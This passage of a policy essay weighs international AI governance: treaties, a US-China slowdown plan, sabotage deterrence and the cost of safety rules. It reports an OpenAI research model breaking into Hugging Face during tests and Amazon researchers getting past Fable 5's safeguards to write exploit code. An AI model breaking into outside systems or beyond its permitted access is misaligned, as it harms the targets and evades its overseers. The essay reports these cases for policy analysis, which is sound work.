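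He could give a better reply by pointing to what AI can already do. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, and the model can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure. A lead of even a few months gives defenders time to repair their software. This is useful no matter when superintelligence arrives, provided Western companies use the time for repairs.

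## The case for limits that bind rivals too

Amodei would lengthen the American lead first and seek China's cooperation later. Others want to deal with China from the start. They agree with Johnson that the West cannot control AI development alone, but conclude that it should restrain its rivals as well as itself, either by agreement or by threatening to wreck any project that goes too far.

### The prisoner's dilemma

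Labs and countries that might slow down face a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* put it in July 2026. In this problem from game theory, two players who each act in their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Some invented values for Washington show how it works. Beijing's are the same with the roles reversed.

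| | China holds back | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3 | 1 |
| US advances | 4 | 2 |

Washington gains a point by advancing, whatever China does. Beijing reasons the same way, so both advance and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Promises don't help, because each side gains by breaking them. An agreement can work if each side would catch the other cheating early enough to stop it from gaining anything. A threat can work if it makes advancing alone worth less than 3.

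These values apply only if whoever builds advanced AI keeps control of it. Suppose instead that whenever anyone advances, there is a probability *p* that humans lose control and everyone gets 0. Advancing alone is then worth 4(1 − *p*), which is less than the 3 each side gets when both hold back if *p* is above 25%. A government that believed the risk was that high would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same. But it would still advance if it expected its rival to, because 2(1 − *p*) is more than 1 − *p*. So leaders who take loss of control seriously have less reason to cheat, but they still need to know what the other side is doing.

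### A treaty to halt development

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop everyone from building superintelligence until somebody knows how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would run the treaty through a council, and each could veto its decisions.

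The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. The 10²⁴ ceiling is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times as many operations. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train better ones with runs above the ceiling.

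To enforce this, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, owners would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep it at a site open to inspection. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to their destination.

The most controversial part of the treaty is a ban on research into more capable general-purpose models, more efficient ways of training them and better AI chips, though research on narrower uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues dislike the ban but think the treaty would fail without it. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take 10²² in a little over four years, which 16 H100s can perform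 in about a week. Governments would then have to inspect small offices as well as large data centres.

The draft assumes that existing models can do little to advance AI research, which already looks doubtful. On that basis, Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that inspectors could concentrate on training, but they warned that if models learned to automate much of that research, governments would also have to control how people used them. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios. Writing code is only part of research, but a halt agreed now would probably need more intrusive inspections than the draft provides for.

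### A slowdown until 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a different proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, the American government makes wise decisions throughout, while other countries pursue their own interests and cheat if it benefits them.

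In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two governments reach a deal in 2029 and stop new training runs while they negotiate the details. They also take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace about 98.5% of existing ones. The chips go to licensed data centres, which each side's auditors can inspect, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

Training then resumes under a ceiling on capability, which both governments raise at the same rate. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek still develop the models and sell access to them. Around 2035, the governments pause when AIs roughly match the best human experts. They spend the next five years using those AIs, under heavy guard, to work out how to make superintelligence safe, and can extend the pause if they fail.

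Plan A's approach to research is nearly the opposite of MIRI's. Companies would have to publish their training methods, but not their models' trained parameters. Outsiders could then spot dangerous practices, and other companies and countries could catch up, so nobody would gain an overwhelming lead. But people running hidden projects could read the published methods too. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one person feared that open research would lead to a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. They wanted to limit such knowledge to vetted researchers, with American and Chinese officials watching each other's labs. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know the method, and either could use it in secret.

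The choice between a halt and a slowdown also depends on how long a treaty is likely to last. The AI Futures Project expects any deal to collapse eventually, as the START nuclear treaties did after about thirty years, and assumes that each side will cheat as much as it can. It calculates that a country hiding 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Governments therefore have to use that time well, and the project thinks expert-level AIs could do safety research much faster than people. MIRI's draft has no end date because Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could trust AIs with safety research.

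Under a slowdown, countries would keep building data centres, so if the deal collapsed, they would race with far more compute than before. A halt would largely avoid this problem. Plan A proposes that each country build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. Each country would then destroy its own chips rather than lose them. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if both the inspections and the destruction work.

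The AI Futures Project thinks China might agree because it is behind and would prefer an enforced tie to losing. The leading American companies have the opposite incentive, and the project expects them to object. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the project puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said on the same podcast that even if Plan A did happen, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

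Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese labs depend so much on American progress that slowing American labs would slow them too. If he is right, Washington could begin before it had a deal, and the dilemma would be less severe than the table suggests, because the United States would lose less by holding back alone.

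### Countries outside the agreement

Both proposals must account for the rest of the world. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, they thought the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

Under MIRI's draft, countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision. They could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military strikes to stop a project aimed at superintelligence. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters, and the others could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

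The military part of the treaty would be hard to apply to Russia. Scher and colleagues accept that Russia and the other permanent members of the UN Security Council would join only if it suited them. Under the draft, members would agree not to treat a limited strike as an act of aggression. If Russia stayed out, it would not have made that promise, and it has nuclear weapons. Members would therefore have to rely mainly on denying Russia chips.

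Plan A offers other countries more and threatens them less. They would follow the rules as observers with little real say, in return for access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls this a nice gesture rather than a necessity, because no country besides the United States and China can do much with AI on its own. Russia would presumably be an observer. If it refused, joint control of the chip supply would limit what it could build, unless it could make or smuggle enough chips.

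### What the AI companies have proposed

The employees who petitioned Washington in *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, asked for much less than either agreement. The petition says that AI research may soon accelerate beyond human understanding or control, and that competition stops companies and countries from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A policy specialist interviewed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) said many of them wanted the option of a slowdown rather than a pause.

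The petition had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to the blogger Willison. Anthropic employees supplied almost half of the early signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. This is good evidence that people in the industry feel trapped by competition, but weaker evidence that their companies would accept limits, since asking the government to develop tools requires little of them.

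Soares complained that the wording was too soft. He thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, while many signatories meant the risk that AI might replace humanity. Another blogger, thezvi, replied in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the ambiguity was deliberate and had helped to attract so many important names. In September, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws went further than the petition. Their letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the labs to agree on a pacing framework immediately.

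On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that frontier labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. These limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

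Such limits need a measure of capability. A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower scores are better. Scores tend to improve smoothly as developers add compute, so a lab could estimate before a training run whether the model would cross a threshold.

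A lab could stay within the limit on perplexity while its model became more dangerous, though. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks. This can make it much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text.

MIRI's count of operations would avoid part of the problem because it includes reinforcement learning, but it would miss improvements in training methods. Labs could combine several measures, though a more complicated rule would leave more room to dispute who had broken it. An agreement among labs also binds only those that join. If Chinese labs declined, Altman and Brockman would face the same objection as anyone else who wants to slow down.

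### Deterrence by sabotage

Another way to bind a rival is to threaten its data centres. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale, set out this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). In 2023 Schmidt had dismissed a pause because it would benefit China. Two years later he argued that neither the United States nor China could safely race for dominance, because the other would stop it.

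Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reason that a government would fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that kept control could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. The government would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, first through covert action and hacking, then through physical attacks if those failed. If each side expects this, neither has much reason to attempt such a project. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

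Sabotage lowers the table's payoff for advancing alone. If it succeeds with probability *q* and leaves Washington with 2 instead of 4, advancing alone is worth 4 − 2*q*, which is less than 3 only if *q* is above 50%. So the threat has to be quite reliable. The attacker must notice the project in time, judge that it has gone too far, be able to stop it, and be willing to risk retaliation.

To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside. They also want governments to keep track of advanced chips. Many of these measures would also belong in a treaty, and according to Longterm Wiki, supporters think deterrence could provide a basis for one. The proposed treaties also rely on threats. MIRI's draft allows military strikes, and Plan A puts each country's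 data centres within its rival's reach.

Deterrence also gives Russia a larger role than either agreement does. A country can sabotage a data centre with hackers or missiles without having a frontier lab of its own. Russia could therefore threaten American or Chinese projects even if it had no chance of matching them.

Longterm Wiki reports that critics at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy have objected that the red lines are unclear, that rivals may not see what is happening, and that sabotage could escalate. The red lines are unclear because nobody can say in advance when a model will become dangerous. If American leaders think they are a year away from provoking an attack and Chinese leaders think the moment has come, the threat will not deter the Americans and China may attack. An agreed measure of capability would help, but it would have to track danger better than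 perplexity does.

Hidden projects are a problem because a government cannot sabotage what it does not know about. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Even when a government finds a data centre, it cannot tell from the building what the models inside can do. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own tests. If a developer can take days to notice what its own model has done, a foreign government may take much longer.

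Critics worry about escalation because both countries have nuclear weapons. A cyberattack might cause only a delay, and the victim might not be sure who did it. But if hacking failed, the attacker would have to accept the rival's lead or attack its territory. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that clear warnings and remote data centres would keep such an attack limited. The victim would still have to believe that the attack was limited, when it might also fear losing its means of retaliation.

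Technology could also weaken the threat of sabotage. Better algorithms would let a country do more with fewer chips, and more efficient chips would use less power and be easier to hide. Developers might learn to spread training across many small sites, which is why MIRI's draft would ban research into doing so. The leading country could use its AI to find and fix the weaknesses a saboteur would need. The follower's AI would improve too, but probably not as fast. Deterrence is therefore likely to be weakest when the leader is close to superintelligence, which is when the follower would need it most.

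## The case that the West can regulate without losing a race

Treaties and sabotage both aim to restrain a rival, but some writers think the West can regulate its own developers without doing so, because people exaggerate what it would lose by regulating. They argue that competition in AI has no finish line, so nobody can win it; that knowledge leaks, so no lead lasts whatever the leader does; and that safety rules would set America back only a little compared with its advantage in compute.

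### No finish line

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan compares competition in AI to the space race. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reply in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that the space race ended when Americans reached the Moon, whereas countries can keep adding military AI capabilities indefinitely. They think a country could win for good only by making sure its rival never competed again, which would mean conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. If policymakers have that in mind, Arbel and Tokson write, they should say so in public.

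Scott Alexander argued in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that electricity made Thomas Edison rich but didn't change the balance of power between countries. Every developed country now has electricity. Alexander was assuming for the sake of argument that AI would matter no more than electricity or cars, an assumption that people who expect superintelligence would dispute.

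The lack of a finish line doesn't settle whether to regulate, and in 2023 Prasad and Welch used it to argue against a pause. But if there is no final prize, governments can't justify taking risks to win it. Arbel and Tokson want governments to weigh the costs and benefits of AI rules as they do for medicines and cars, and some rules might fail that test.

### Leads that leak

OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own. Arbel and Tokson think the release itself gave competitors the most important information, which was that the approach worked. Rivals also copy models more directly. Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese labs.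 On this view, the faster Western labs move, the more their rivals can copy or steal.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses leaks in a broader case against the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". That belief makes sense only if a burst of unregulated speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri rejects all three. On security, Abiri argues that racing without rules would soon give adversaries the same tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would eventually lead to systems that nobody controls.

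Abiri's evidence on leads comes from Stanford University's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This happened although the United States had about ten times as much compute and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. (Stanford's next report warned that private figures probably understate Chinese spending because they leave out state funds, according to The Next Web (2026).)

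These percentages show that Chinese models improved quickly, but they don't measure how many months separated the two countries. Users' votes can also fail to reflect differences on harder work. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024, partly because the best models were approaching the maximum score.

Some technologies are much harder for rivals to copy. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which manufacturers use to print the most advanced chips. Leaders in both have stayed ahead for decades because rivals need factories and practical know-how that they can't get from a research paper. The United States could therefore lose a lead in training methods within months and still keep a lead in chips for years. The argument that the West would give up little by adopting safety rules relies on the lead in chips.

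### What safety rules would cost

Alexander estimated the cost of regulation in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He assumed for the sake of argument that there is a race and considered three measures: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill proposed by the policy analyst Dean Ball. Broadly, they would make the largest developers publish their safety policies and their rules for their models' behaviour, protect whistleblowers, test whether models could help cause mass casualties, and report any that could to the government.

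Alexander estimated the cost of the tests from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar work. He put these at about $5 million and $15 million a year, and assumed that a company paying higher salaries would spend $25 million. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25–75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% in total. He added another 1% for external safety audits and a way to track the location of chips, which he expected campaigners to seek next.

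If the United States has ten times China's compute and safety rules make training 2% more expensive, the advantage falls to 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8. Alexander also considered that he might be wrong by a factor of ten, and that there might be ten such burdens. The table applies his arithmetic to those cases.

| Assumption | Added cost of training | Compute advantage left |
|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 0.1% | 9.99 |
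| Tests, complexity, staff and delay | 1% | 9.9 |
| The same, plus audits and chip tracking | 2% | 9.8 |
| One burden ten times as costly as he thought | 10% | 9.1 |
| Ten burdens of that size | 100% | 5 |

The division is correct, but $25–75 billion looks too high for one model. The research group Epoch AI put OpenAI's entire spending on compute for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. It estimated that only about a tenth of the 2024 total went on the final training runs of released models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projections of $1–3 billion per model for late 2027. If a model cost $3 billion, $25 million of tests would add 0.8%. A total burden ten times as large would add about 8%, leaving an advantage of 9.2.

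A lab's total budget may be a fairer comparison, because the lab can use the same testing staff for several models. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A burden of $250 million a year would be about 0.6% of spending at that rate. Alexander's conclusion is therefore better supported than his figure for GPT-6.

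### The compute advantage since 2025

Alexander's tenfold advantage dates from late 2025. (The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) released a recording of the essay on 2 December.) Estimates vary with what people count:

- **Existing supercomputers, October 2025.** The think tank IFP put the American advantage at about fivefold in IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025).
- **Chips acquired during 2026.** IFP projected a ratio of 31 to 1 if China could neither buy nor smuggle American chips, and about 11 to 1 with smuggling.
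- **Ownership at the end of 2025.** Five American companies owned over 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies just over 5%, or about 14 to 1, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This leaves out smuggled chips and foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.
- **Location, October 2026.** About 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and 10% in China, or about 7 to 1, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

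Tenfold was a reasonable middle figure, and an extra cost of 2% would hardly change a sevenfold advantage either. That cost would matter even less in competition with Russia. In the October 2026 count, Russia and all other countries besides the United States and China together have 18% of the compute, and the United States has about four times that much.

Alexander infers that a country with ten times the compute will have a model ten times bigger, but much of the AI compute that Epoch AI counts worldwide is not in use at the leading labs. A national lead in compute therefore does not necessarily produce an equal lead in model size. Chinese labs could narrow the gap between models by using a larger share of their country's chips.

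Alexander's more important comparison is with chip sales. IFP estimated that selling China the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's best chip, would reduce the American advantage in new compute from 31-fold to less than fourfold. In January 2026 the US government instead allowed sales of the older H200, possibly up to one million chips, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). By Epoch AI's median estimate, China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, a third of them smuggled. An H200 has roughly the same processing power as an H100, so a million of them would increase China's compute by about half. That would cut a tenfold American advantage to less than sevenfold. Anyone who opposes safety tests because of the race but supports these sales, as Sacks has, is objecting to the policy that would reduce the American lead less.

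### Costs that a budget misses

Regulation's delays may matter more than its expense. Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, making training 2% more expensive would shorten the lead by three to six days. A rule that delayed a lab's progress by three months would shorten it by between an eighth and a quarter. Waiting for permission to start training would cause such a delay, but testing a finished model needn't, because the lab can work on the next one in the meantime.

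Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* makes the best case that Alexander's percentages are too low. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, but slows everyone else by much more than 2.5%. Safety rules could also slow an AI lab and put off some of the people it wants to hire, and governments rarely remove rules. This is plausible, but the essay doesn't measure the slowdown, and Facebook evidently thinks its lawyers are worth it. Outside audits could be a heavier burden than Alexander allows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which supports such audits, accepts that small startups unable to afford them might not launch products. Legislators can avoid much of that harm by exempting small developers.

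The design of a rule matters as well as its aim. Alexander's example of a badly designed one is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess it every year for discrimination. Such a law could discourage thousands of organisations from using AI at all. The use of AI is where China hopes to do well. Chan told a congressional committee that China's policymakers are aiming for useful applications rather than artificial general intelligence. Abiri's example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

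Abiri goes further and argues that good rules can speed up innovation. A British scheme for testing new financial products under supervision cut the time firms needed for authorisation by 40%. The median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Both examples show that a well-run regulator is faster than a badly run one, but they don't show that companies move faster with a regulator than without one.

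Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration and rigid labour markets, rather than to the digital rules that usually get the blame. Bradford accepts that those rules have real costs, especially for smaller firms.

Some safety rules might help the United States compete. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chip tracking would make smuggling harder. Alexander therefore thinks it is too early to say whether safety rules would reduce or increase the American lead.

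### China's own rules

Chinese regulators issued binding rules for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, in July 2023, and the rules took effect that August. In January 2025 Sacks nevertheless wrote that President Biden's order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added that China obviously would not.

Companies covered by the rules must pass a security assessment, register their algorithms with the government and keep their output in line with "core socialist values". Baidu, the Chinese search company, had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it. Abiri writes that most leading models later got through the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standard, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

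China does regulate its AI developers, and its progress since 2023 shows that a country can advance quickly while reviewing models before release. But the rules apply to services for the public, not to research, and much of their purpose is political censorship. The government also dropped a plan to license every service in advance, a decision Abiri sees as a Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice. An American law that limited training would put a burden on American labs that Chinese labs do not face under these rules.

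### If AI speeds up AI research

People who expect AI to improve itself have a stronger reply. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes races with "momentum", in which each step ahead is worth more than the last. AI that is 5% better than a rival's might bring an extra 5% of world output, while AI that is 10% better might bring 20%. Goldstein and Salib conclude that rivals who are nearly level should call a truce, but the same reasoning gives a country with a comfortable lead a reason to press on, because it gains more from each further step.

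Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would produce a lasting lead. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, and think a rival would soon catch up once its own AI began improving itself. But a rival wouldn't necessarily catch up just because its AI had begun improving itself. If both countries' AI doubled in capability every month, the one that started three months earlier would always be eight times as capable. Whether three months mattered would depend on what the leader could do with that advantage. Aschenbrenner thought the leader might disable its rival's forces.

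In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated thousands of runs of competition between two economies, one of which began 3 to 24 months ahead. In about a fifth of the runs, the follower's economy converged with the leader's. In about half, the leader's income grew to at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of those runs included AI that accelerated its own progress. When investment could adjust quickly, a three-month head start led to a gap that large in 46% of runs, and a 24-month head start in 62%. A short lead could therefore matter a great deal if AI improves itself.

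These shares depend on the range from which Sytsma randomly drew the strength of self-improvement, so they are not forecasts. About five-eighths of the values in that range make a technological lead grow by itself, so most runs included self-improvement from the start. The model also assumes that nobody loses control of AI, although that is one of the dangers safety rules are meant to reduce.

Even so, three to six days is a small part of a lead measured in months. Momentum is a good argument against rules that would delay American labs by weeks or months, but not against requiring them to test their models and publish the results. Liability is harder to judge, and Alexander's estimate doesn't include it. Making developers pay for harm costs them little until harm occurs, but fear of lawsuits could delay their releases.

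A halt would shrink the American lead much more. On Alexander's scale, six months without progress would use up between a quarter and a half of it if China kept advancing. He points out that most people who want a pause want China to join it, and accepts that competition with China would be a relevant objection to rules that slowed American AI substantially. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly recommends preparations that would be worthwhile even if AI never automated AI research, but its contributors say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides.

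## What Western governments can do to their own developers

The objection that restraint only helps rivals applies only if Western governments can restrain their own developers. For frontier models, this depends mainly on the US government, because American companies make nearly all of the West's strongest models. In June 2026 it took two of those models offline within hours, although Congress had never passed a law for that purpose. Most of the government's other measures depend on the companies' consent.

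### Laws in Europe and the American states

The European Union has the broadest law. Its AI Act has covered general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, since August 2025. Developers have extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. They must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce any large-scale risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model and, from August 2026, can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

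These duties mostly concern models that companies offer in Europe. An American lab could train a stronger model, use it at home to speed up its own research, and not release it in Europe. The Act doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic was spending that much on compute about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone would hardly deter a large lab, though bad publicity might.

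The Trump administration has tried to get rid of some state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration needs the courts or Congress. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge the laws, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The department then joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms. The law firm Pillsbury also describes a bipartisan draft bill from around the start of June 2026 that would create federal rules and temporarily override certain state laws.

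### Voluntary testing, then a compulsory shutdown

Washington usually tests AI models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The centre can evaluate models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called this a sharp change for a White House that had put speed first to beat China.

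The change had limits. On 21 May Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). The revised order he signed on 2 June called for a framework under which developers would voluntarily give the government access to certain frontier models for 30 days before release (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). The order expressly disclaimed any authority to require licences or permits (Alston & Bird, *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*). Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). They still had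 not published it on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department issued a compulsory one requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The order covered all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for use in defending software. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

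The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one. Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official who described the order as a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

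Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later found that all the other models it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the order did little to keep this ability from foreign hackers.

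The legal basis was also shaky. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the order to all foreigners. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had held in published opinions since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer sued to overturn the order.

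Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised government evaluators earlier access to its models, help from its staff and a share of its compute. Another developer had meanwhile agreed, at the government's request, to release its new models to a small group of partners first. In *License to model* (2026), HSF Kramer asks how voluntary pre-release review can be after this. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best models overnight may not feel free to refuse review.

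So Washington can quickly stop a company from offering a model, but export controls are poorly suited to slowing the development of the next one. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that barring foreign employees could lock out researchers needed to fix the problem and, over time, drive away the talent behind the American lead. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set clear standards and a proper process.

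Governments also might not use such power to encourage caution. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute that began when the company asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

### What Europe and Britain can reach

Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. A few days later, British users lost access to the model because of a US government order. Britain has expert testers and is home to Google DeepMind, but DeepMind's American owner could move work elsewhere if British rules became too strict.

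The European Union has even less AI development to restrain, and stopping every European lab would hardly slow progress at the frontier. Its main developer of competitive models is the French company Mistral. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* contrasts the EU's plan to mobilise about €200 billion for AI over several years with the $700 billion that four American companies could spend in 2026 alone.

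Europe has more influence as a customer. American labs want access to its 450 million consumers, and may find it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere than to maintain two versions of a model. But the EU worries about falling further behind. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI until 2027 or 2028, officially to give European companies breathing room against American and Chinese competitors. Those duties are separate from the ones on general-purpose models, but the proposal shows that foreign competition can weaken a Western rule.

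Europe's strongest hold over frontier AI may be its role in the chip supply. Nvidia designs its chips in California and has most of its advanced ones made in Taiwan, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China. In principle, it could also block sales to factories that make chips for American labs. That would slow the growth of compute over several years but leave existing data centres running, and it would start a serious dispute with Washington. A Dutch government seems very unlikely to do this alone.

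### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, developers of frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.
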